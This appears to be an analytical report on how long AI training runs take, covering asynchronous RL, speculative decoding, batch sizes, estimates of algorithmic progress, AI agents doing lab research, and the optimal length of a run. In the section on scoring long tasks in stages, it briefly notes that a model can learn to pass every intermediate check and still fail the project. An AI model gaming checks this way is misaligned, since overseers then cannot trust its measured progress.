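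*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) examined what happens when training goes past the limit, using GRPO, a common RL method, without any correction for old data. In its experiments on Llama models, training collapsed when the delay multiplied by the learning rate exceeded a roughly constant value. By that rule, allowing twice the delay means halving the learning rate, which can cancel some of the time saved. Developers can also discard the most outdated rollouts. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that a selective filter improved results on maths problems and kept most of the speed of asynchronous training.

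### Making rollouts finish sooner

Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, a model from early 2025, used partial rollouts. The system sets a maximum number of tokens per cycle, saves any rollout that reaches it, and resumes that rollout in the next cycle. A few very long rollouts then no longer delay the whole batch, although each still takes as long as before and mixes text from several versions of the model. AReaL interrupts unfinished rollouts whenever new weights arrive, rather than at a fixed maximum, and then resumes them. Fu and colleagues tested this feature separately and found that it raised generation speed by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 17% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

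Speculative decoding speeds up the rollouts themselves. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Most of the time in a pass goes to reading the main model's weights, so checking four tokens can take little longer than generating one. The main model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then replaces that one. The rule for accepting and replacing guesses leaves the probability of every possible output unchanged, so the draft model doesn't change the distribution of the training data.

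In Iso and colleagues' 185-second cycle, speculative decoding cut generation from 134 seconds to 87 and the whole cycle to 137, making the cycle 1.35 times as fast. Guessing more tokens at a time doesn't necessarily help. Generation was 1.5 times as fast with three guesses as with none, but with seven it was slower than with none, because the main model wasted too much work on wrong guesses. Asynchronous training also leaves less time to save, and adding speculative decoding to it made each cycle 1.24 times as fast.

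Results on larger models are similar. In *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) kept the draft model up to date by training it alongside the main one. Whole runs became 1.19 to 1.88 times as fast on models with up to 122 billion parameters. On simulated office work with tools, rollouts were 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast, but training as a whole was only 1.26 to 1.41 times as fast because generation took 56% of each cycle. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports a 1.7-times speed-up in its large-scale training runs.

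Hardware with faster memory helps in the same way. NVIDIA rates the GB200's memory at 8 terabytes a second, 2.4 times the H100's. Cerebras and Groq make chips that store weights on the processor, where reading them is much faster. But each chip holds far fewer weights than a GPU's memory, so a large model must be spread over many chips. Iso, Wang, Piché, Fu and their colleagues all used NVIDIA GPUs, so their results don't show how much a whole RL run would gain from such hardware. By Amdahl's law, generating ten times as fast would shorten Iso and colleagues' cycle from 185 seconds to 65.

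### Fewer and larger updates

A developer can also reduce the number of updates by training on more rollouts in each one. Li and colleagues tested this with a model that has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They kept the hardware the same and varied the number of maths problems per update, with eight rollouts per problem. They also raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, because an update based on more data is less noisy and can safely be larger. The table shows what it took to reach a score of about 77% on competition problems.

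| Problems per update | Updates | Rollouts used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

As the batch grew to 1,024 problems, the model learned equally well from each rollout and the chips generated rollouts more efficiently, so training time fell by 29%. With even larger batches, the model needed 60% more rollouts and the run took longer. Pretraining has a similar threshold, called the critical batch size. Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals, so the number of updates is approximate.

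When the batch was doubled from 128 to 256 but the learning rate was left unchanged, the run took 16.9 hours instead of 9.5. A developer who doesn't adjust the learning rate could wrongly conclude that larger batches don't work.

For long tasks, the table's update counts matter more than its hours. Going from 120 updates to 15 cuts the sequential part of training to an eighth. If the same saving applied to 1,000 updates with million-token rollouts, the run would take 14 days instead of 116, given enough chips to generate the larger batches. Even the batch of 4,096 problems could be worthwhile when rollouts take 2.8 hours. Its six updates would take about 17 hours of generation, compared with 42 hours for 15 updates, although it would need 60% more rollouts in total.

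### How much more RL improves a model

The number of updates a developer needs also depends on how performance grows with RL compute. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, mostly on maths problems. They found that the share of new problems a model solves, *R*, follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, *A* is the highest share it will reach with that method, and *C* is the compute used so far. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With *B* = 2, close to the value measured for the paper's best method, the model has made 80% of the possible gain at twice *C*_mid and 94% at four times *C*_mid.

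Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well, so developers can save time by using such curves to stop unpromising methods early. The sequential limit also sets a minimum time for a run this long. At 100 tokens a second, rollouts of 14,000 tokens, their standard maximum, take 140 seconds, so 7,400 strictly on-policy updates would take 12 days on any number of chips. With the delay of eight updates that they allowed, the minimum is about a day and a half.

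Some changes slow a run at first but improve the final result. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly but eventually performed better. Larger batches had the same effect. A developer with a fixed deadline might therefore choose shorter rollouts and accept weaker final performance.

Most runs probably never get near that ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the flattening appears only late in training, beyond what most developers can afford. Before that, a simpler rule, that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, fits about as well. In maths, both rules reliably predicted results at up to twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. If the simpler rule holds and the hardware doesn't change, a second month of RL adds as much to the score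 as the second half of the first month did, and the next gain of that size takes two more months.

### Will longer tasks slow progress?

As models improve, developers train them on longer tasks and wait longer for each score. In his 2026 *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why progress seemed as fast as ever, even though it should slow down if a model has to work for days before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

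Ord estimates that late in pretraining, a model can learn about 3 bits of information from each token. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit per rollout, so a million-token rollout provides at most a millionth of a bit per token. He acknowledges that this is only an upper limit on learning, that graders can give partial scores, and that one bit about success can be worth more than many bits about the wording of a random web page.

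Ord's calculation concerns the amount of computing, which developers can increase by using more chips. If each update uses 8,192 rollouts of a million tokens, and the model has 35 billion active parameters, like Microsoft AI's, then generating and learning from the rollouts for 1,000 updates takes about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just over a third of what Microsoft AI used for pretraining. The real figure would be higher, because this estimate leaves out the extra arithmetic for very long contexts and RL uses chips less efficiently. Still, a large developer could afford it. Rollouts of ten million tokens would take ten times as much computing, and at that length Ord's objection becomes serious.

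Training on shorter tasks can reduce the wait for each score, which adding more chips does not do. *LoongRL* (2025) trained models on documents of 16,000 tokens and found that the skills they learned carried over to documents of 128,000 tokens. This is encouraging but limited evidence for longer tasks, because finding facts in a long document is different from working on a project for days. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, suggests in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* that persistence matters as much as intelligence on long tasks. If so, a model that has learned to keep going may need few long rollouts to use skills it learned on short ones.

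Developers can also score a task before it ends. If a million-token project has ten stages and a grader can check each one, a model can practise a single stage from a saved starting point. Each rollout then has 100,000 tokens and takes 17 minutes at 100 tokens a second, so 1,000 sequential updates take 12 days. But someone has to decide what counts as good progress partway through, and a model can learn to pass every intermediate check and still fail at the project.

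These remedies may explain why longer tasks haven't visibly slowed progress, but other explanations are possible. Goedecke argues that fixing mistakes in training software could save enough computing to outweigh the cost of longer tasks. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to another of Ord's essays, says that there is little data on RL scaling and that RL has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. Neither source measures how much of the recent progress came from such savings. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) said longer RL steps might lengthen training runs, but didn't expect this in the short term.

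The long-task argument is most convincing where the model has to wait for the real world. With a one-day experiment in every rollout, 1,000 on-policy updates take 3.1 years. Batches eight times as large could reduce the number of updates to 125, and also allowing rollouts to be eight updates old would cut the time to 16 days. But these two remedies may conflict. Li and colleagues' rule raises the learning rate 2.8 times for the larger batches, and *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* implies that the safe delay then shrinks from eight updates to two. With that shorter delay, the run would take about 46 days, with roughly 25,000 experiments running at once. A developer could run that many software tests, but hardly that many laboratory experiments.

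## How better methods shorten the time to a given capability

The training-time identity starts with the FLOP a run needs, and that number falls as methods improve. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given capability. It comes from better model designs, better training rules and, despite the name, better data. At a rate of 3× a year, a run that takes 90 days now would take 30 days on the same chips a year later, and would produce an equally capable model. In general,

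days later = days now / rate^years

Published estimates of the yearly rate differ widely. The table shows how the length of a 90-day run would change under a low, a middle and a high estimate.

| Yearly rate | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 71 days | 56 days | 35 days |
| 3× | 52 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| 10× | 28 days | 9 days | under 1 day |

These figures assume that time savings are proportional to FLOP savings. According to Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, the two track each other well, and improvements that don't show up in a FLOP count are relatively minor.

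A run close to the limit on batch size would save less time. If a new method needs only a third of the data, the critical batch size also shrinks, so the number of steps falls by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 3. A 90-day run would then take about 50 days. Frontier runs probably aren't that close to the limit yet.

### How researchers measure the rate

The best-known estimate is now history, since its data end in 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected about 231 language models from 2012 onwards, with their loss on standard sets of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They started from a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

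loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that no model can eliminate, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to real models. Ho and colleagues then replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the publication date, so the formula treats a newer model as if it were bigger and trained on more text than it really was. They estimated the growth rates that best explain why newer models beat older ones of the same size.

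Computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two growth rates add up. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective computation would double every 8.4 months. The central estimate was that the computation needed for a given loss halved at this same rate, every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means effective computation grew 2.7× per year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×.

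Loss on old newspaper articles is a poor guide to what a current model can do, so newer studies use benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into a single capability scale and relates it to training computation, roughly as

capability = *k* × log(FLOP) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more computation, and *b* is everything else, including better methods. Suppose ten times as much computation adds 10 points, and *b* rises by 5 points a year. A year of better methods then adds as many points as using about 3.2 times as much computation, which is half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

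A simpler approach is to pick one capability level and track the least training computation any model has used to reach it. This can give absurd results because there are so few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million.

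### Why the estimates disagree

Recent estimates are mostly higher than the one from 2024. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability level with less computation than any earlier model. It estimated a rate of 16× to 60× per year, with an overall guess of 20×. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho put the rate at around 10× per year, including post-training improvements, but added that his estimate might change from day to day.

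| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss after pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark capability, models with the most efficient methods | 9× | 3–40× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
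| MIRI | Benchmark capability, catching up with earlier models | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach leaves out gains from better data, while the benchmark studies include them, along with some gains from post-training. The high figures also include progress by companies catching up to an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first.

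Some of the statistical models behind these estimates assume that every lab has equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that relaxing this assumption could reduce the rate of progress in one of Ho's estimates by up to a factor of nine. Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress if developers train specifically for them.

A rate of 3× a year seems a reasonable working figure for a developer repeating its own earlier result, but 2× or 10× wouldn't be surprising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a similar figure for the falling cost of running open models, 3.2× a year at a fixed score on hard science questions, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. But running costs can fall without training getting faster. For example, a small model trained to imitate a large one can be much cheaper to run, but this doesn't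 make the large one any quicker to train.

### A few big changes, many small ones, or better data

The 2024 estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period, and found that these inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other inventions in the literature added less than another tenfold, so together they explain less than a hundredfold gain.

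*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* closed most of the gap by varying the size of the training run. Before the Transformer, many language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of over 20,000 times. The paper attributes 72% of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers. Most of the rest comes from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction in favor of more data and fewer parameters.

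The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this result depends on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000, but it is still a serious problem for the older estimates. Byrnes (2026) illustrates why in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. A developer that switched in 2018 and then only bought more chips would appear to have made a tenfold algorithmic gain. Byrnes thinks core training methods have otherwise improved by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, though he says he has no experience of training language models.

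*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the extreme version of this into a formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training computation. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* alone changes nothing, because there isn't enough computation to use the better algorithms. Doubling *T* as well raises capability to 400.

If real methods behave even partly like this, the 30-day figure is too optimistic. A run cut from 90 days to 30 on the same chips uses a third of the computation, and a method that works best in big runs loses some of its advantage when the run shrinks.

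Ho notes in the Epoch AI essay that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. They can also train a model on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT's performance with 3% of its training computation.

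Distillation helps a company that is behind more than one that is ahead. The 3% leaves out the training of the original model, and a developer trying to reach a new capability has no stronger model to copy. Other improvements in data do help at the frontier, but they move some of the work from the training run to the months before it.

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a small 2019 model, in seven days on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat software now takes three hours on eight H100s to train a model that performs as well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. That is 56 times as fast with a quarter as many chips. An H100's rated speed is about eight times that of a TPU v3, so the new run uses roughly 1/28 of the rated computation. Over seven years, that is a 1.6-fold reduction per year from better methods, data and use of the chips combined.

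Byrnes attributes more of nanochat's gain to methods and data. The cost of the run fell from about $43,000 to $73, and he credits cheaper hardware with a factor of 6 and everything else with a factor of 100. But in this comparison an H100 also costs less than half as much per hour as a TPU v3 did, so hardware probably explains a factor of about 21.

### Why developers train a stronger model instead

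If training methods become three times as efficient, a developer can match last year's 90-day run in 30 days on the same chips, or train for another 90 days and get a model as good as 270 days with the old methods would produce. The shorter run can be worth doing to make a smaller version of last year's model that is cheaper to serve, but customers will usually pay more for a model that can do something new.

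The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training computation for the largest models is also growing about 5× a year, on top of efficiency gains of 2× to 6× a year. If efficiency improved 3× a year, effective computation would grow 15× a year. Better methods therefore let developers reach new capabilities sooner even when training runs don't get shorter, although fast progress is also a reason to keep runs short.

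### Speedruns and the problem of scale

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. It started in 2024 at 45 minutes, and by early 2025 contestants had cut the time to under three minutes. This 15-fold improvement took less than a year, a much faster pace than most estimates for large models.

There are two reasons not to expect the same gain from frontier runs. Some of it came from tuning the software for one small model on one type of chip. As Byrnes points out, this kind of gain is limited because chip utilisation can't exceed 100%. One contestant gained 9% by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the code uses. A frontier lab has presumably already made improvements like this.

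Many speedrun tricks don't work on bigger models. The AI start-up Magic says it found this when it tried them in its own research. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic nevertheless claims that its methods are more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open models. It says it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of around $0.5 million.

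This is a company's statement about its own product, though Magic took some precautions, such as testing on private code and asking another company to check the rival models' scores. Magic chose its data to favour coding and AI research, so some of the saving comes from giving less weight to other subjects. Its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 120-fold on computer science papers but 29-fold on physics papers. The comparison also leaves out the base models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which aren't public.

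If the claim holds up, it would count against the view that only a few big changes matter. Magic attributes its gain to "tens of changes" in the model, the optimiser, the training objective and the data. Thirty changes that each save 8% would be enough for a tenfold gain. As an example of a more ordinary gain, Magic says Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appears to be 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which came out about a year earlier.

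### What AI agents find on their own

AI agents can now search for better training methods without help. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun where the goal is an optimiser that needs the fewest training steps. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The table shows four of the stronger results.

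| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days | Experiments | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 811 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 292 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 713 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 963 | 36% |

Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%. If that carried over to a frontier run and each step took as long as before, a 90-day run would take 75 days. With the human record's reduction, it would take 71. These savings are useful but much smaller than a threefold reduction, and the speedrun's history suggests that some of the gain would disappear in a larger model.

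Fable 5 made half of its progress on the first day and took more than a week to make the rest. Running more experiments didn't guarantee a better result. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963, more than Fable 5, but closed less than half as much of the gap. The choice of experiments evidently matters a lot. None of the 18 models tested was from OpenAI's newer GPT-6 series, so current agents may do better.

Fable 5 averaged one experiment every 15 minutes, which is possible only because the speedrun model is so small. If each experiment took a day and the agent had to see its result before planning the next one, 811 experiments would take more than two years.

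### How much of the research AI does

Agents already do a lot of routine research work inside the labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

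Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may simply have got better at choosing what to delegate.

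Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate weights each task by the human working time it takes.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Over 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous. Having a company's model rate its own contribution is not ideal, but the rise since February is probably too large to be only rating error.

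Neither figure measures how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be smaller, because people have to supervise Claude, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work. OpenAI's 46% is even harder to convert into a speed-up, because researchers may have to spend time checking and redoing failed attempts.

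### Experiments still need chips and time

Speeding up one part of a research process can save at most the time that part takes, an instance of Amdahl's law. If testing an idea takes two days of a researcher's work and three days of computing, agents that do the researcher's part ten times as fast make the whole test only about 1.6 times as fast. A lab can run more tests at once, but only if it has enough chips.

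OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) makes the same point about the company's own figures. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's supply of computing had grown too. The company expects the hardest tasks to automate to become the main bottleneck, and says computing may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

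Small experiments can't always replace large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An agent can try hundreds of ideas on a tiny model in a week, but someone still has to test which of them work on a large one. That can take days on thousands of chips, and choosing a bad idea to test wastes that computing time.

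The amount of code a lab writes is no better as a measure. Suppose each research result needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the two take equal time. Even infinitely fast coding would then at most double the number of results and the amount of useful code. This limit came up in the discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If a lab writes eight times as much code, either the proportions have changed or much of the new code adds little. The extra code might, for instance, let researchers test many more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

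A better measure of the speed-up is how fast the models improve. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

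METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. This estimate is stronger evidence than a task success rate because it already includes the time spent waiting for experiments.

However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. There was no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also be faster than progress on messier work.

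If a doubling applied to algorithmic progress alone, a rate of 3× a year would become 9×, and the 90-day run would take 10 days a year later instead of 30. METR's figure doesn't show that this is happening, since capability scores also reflect computing power and spending on data.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Phil Trammell's July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, suggests that over a longer period progress could run into limits even with millions of automated researchers, because they would still have to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

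## Why developers end a run after months

A training run usually keeps the methods it started with, and often the same chips, while better ones keep appearing. A run that goes on too long therefore falls behind one that starts later. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) used this to estimate the longest run worth doing. With Epoch AI's 2025 inputs, the estimate is about 8.6 months. Frontier runs of known length have been much shorter, so other pressures must matter too.

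### The best time to start

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for chips and has to finish a model in 12 months. Each year, computing power per dollar grows 1.35× and methods become 3× as efficient, so waiting a year makes each month of training worth about four times as much. If the developer starts now, it gets 12 months of training at today's standard. If it waits 3.4 months, it has 8.6 months left, each worth 1.49 months at today's standard, for a total of 12.8 months. If it waits nine months, it has three months left, each worth 2.9, for a total of 8.6.

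To find the best length in general, let *g_H* and *g_S* be the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. A run of *L* years has to start *L* years before the deadline, with the chips and methods of that date, so

effective computation ∝ *L* × e^(−(*g_H* + *g_S*)*L*)

A longer run has more hours, but each hour is worth less. The derivative is proportional to 1 − (*g_H* + *g_S*)*L*, which is positive for short runs and negative for long ones. It reaches zero at the best length:

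*L* = 1 / (*g_H* + *g_S*)

*Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (Emberson and Edelman, 2025) uses improvement rates of 1.35× a year for hardware and 3× a year for methods, the second of which is close to the 2024 estimate for language models. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.30 and 1.10, which add up to 1.40, so *L* is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. Because both rates are uncertain, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

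The result depends mostly on how fast methods improve. If they improve 10× a year, Ho's best guess for all training, the best run length drops to 4.6 months. Newer hardware figures make little difference. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49× a year since 2023. Using that figure would shorten the best length from 8.6 months to 8.0.

The table shows how much effective computation a run achieves by a fixed deadline, as a share of the most it could achieve.

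| Length of run | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% | 47% |
| 2 months | 50% | 76% |
| 3 months | 67% | 92% |
| 6 months | 94% | 96% |
| 12 months | 94% | 52% |
| 18 months | 70% | 21% |

A developer can miss the best run length by a lot without losing much. If methods improve 3× a year, a three-month run still gets two-thirds of the maximum. If they improve 10× a year, a three-month run gets 92% of the maximum, while a year-long run gets just over half.

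One objection is that developers don't work to fixed deadlines and are often happy to wait longer for a better result. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many labs start runs at different times, so the biggest new model in any quarter will come from the lab whose run was closest to the best length.

The objection also has a mathematical reply that predates it. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues calculated, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, when an astronomer should buy a computer to finish a given calculation as early as possible. They assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months. They found that the astronomer should wait until the calculation would take 26 months (18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), or start at once if it would already take less. This is the same formula without a deadline.

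With the 2025 inputs, a training job that would take 24 months if started today finishes soonest, after about 17 months, if the developer waits almost nine months and then trains for 8.6. A job that would take three months should start immediately. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on how long a run should last, and a developer with a smaller job has no reason to train for that long.

### What changed after 2022

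The corresponding estimate in 2022 was 14.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues used continuous rates of 0.281 a year for hardware and 0.541 for methods, equivalent to yearly improvements of 1.32× and 1.72×. The hardware rate has barely changed since. The continuous rate for methods has doubled because the old one came from image recognition, where efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, and the new one comes from language models.

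Sevilla and colleagues also considered growing budgets, which give a developer another reason to wait. For a developer that had to buy all its chips at the start, the best run length in 2022 was 6.5 months. Emberson and Edelman left budgets out because they believe developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

Adding chips only partly solves the problem, since the new chips still have to run the old methods. In May 2026 Epoch AI added this case to the 2022 analysis. With *g_I* as the growth rate of the budget and *G* = *g_H* + *g_I*, the best length solves

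(1 + *g_S*/*G*) *g_H* *L* + (*g_S* *g_I*/*G*²)(e^(*GL*) − 1) = 1

The 2022 inputs give 10.2 months. With the 2025 inputs and budgets growing 3.5× a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for the growth of training costs, the equation gives about 6.4 months. For a company whose spending is growing quickly, 6.4 months is probably a better estimate than 8.6.

### Have runs kept getting longer?

Epoch AI's trend line for training time rises 1.4× a year and meets the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. The 90% interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029, because both the trend and the limit are uncertain.

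The largest runs tell a somewhat different story. These are some of the durations that Epoch AI has recorded:

| Model | Published | Training computation (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
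| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Nearly all the lengthening happened before GPT-4. After that, the biggest runs stayed at around three months, while the trend line kept rising and had reached four months by the time Grok 3 came out. (The 89 days for Llama is more than the 68 to 75 that the training-time identity gives, perhaps because Meta did part of the run on half the chips.)

Some of the longest recent runs were by developers with less computing power. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days and used less than a fifth of GPT-4's computation. LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days in 2025 and used even less computation. For a developer that can't get more chips, a longer run may be the only way to train a bigger model.

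In 2026, when the trend line had reached about six months, Microsoft AI's run took three weeks and Arcee AI's took 33 days, but neither was close to the largest of the year. The best clue about how long a very large run takes comes from Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI. According to the blogger alby13 (2026), he said that pretraining a model with 10 trillion parameters takes about two months, and that the company was training seven models at once on Colossus 2.

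IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) reports that one SpaceXAI model, with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training by May, and that in mid-July Musk expected another, with 2 trillion, to finish its initial training the following week. These dates don't show how long either run took, because the two may have overlapped.

The few known runs of 2026 were therefore well below the trend, and there is no public sign of a six-month run. Bigger clusters make short runs possible, but developers don't use them only to shorten runs. Grok 3 trained for 90 days on a cluster of about 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, so it could in theory repeat that run in six days. SpaceXAI has used the site to train larger models, and several at a time.

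### Do developers plan this way?

Developers probably don't use this theory to decide when to end a run. In 2023, students in a mentorship programme with Epoch AI researchers checked it against 95 past runs. The longest had taken six months, which was over the tightest limit at the time, 5.4 months, but within all the others. The reasoning behind the limits fit the evidence much less well, because developers had used chips that were on average 2.5 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing power they got per dollar. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that progress in hardware and software was too hard to predict for anyone to plan a run around it.

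The students also found that longer runs got much more computation per dollar, which suggests that most developers could have gained by training for longer. This is weaker evidence because the students charged the full price of the chips to each run, so using the same chips for twice as long doubles the computation per dollar almost by definition.

In practice, a company keeps its chips after a run and uses them for the next one or to serve customers. This explains why so many runs used old hardware, and it weakens the case for waiting. But the limit doesn't depend much on hardware. For a developer whose cluster never changes, *g_H* drops out of the formula, and methods improving at 3× a year still give a limit of 10.9 months. The limit can therefore be about right even if no one chooses a start date by comparing chip prices.

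Hardware also improves in jumps. Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200. Most runs are too short for a new generation to arrive in the middle. If there are *T* months until the deadline and a chip that is *k* times better value arrives in *w* months, waiting pays only if

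*w* < *T*(1 − 1/*k*)

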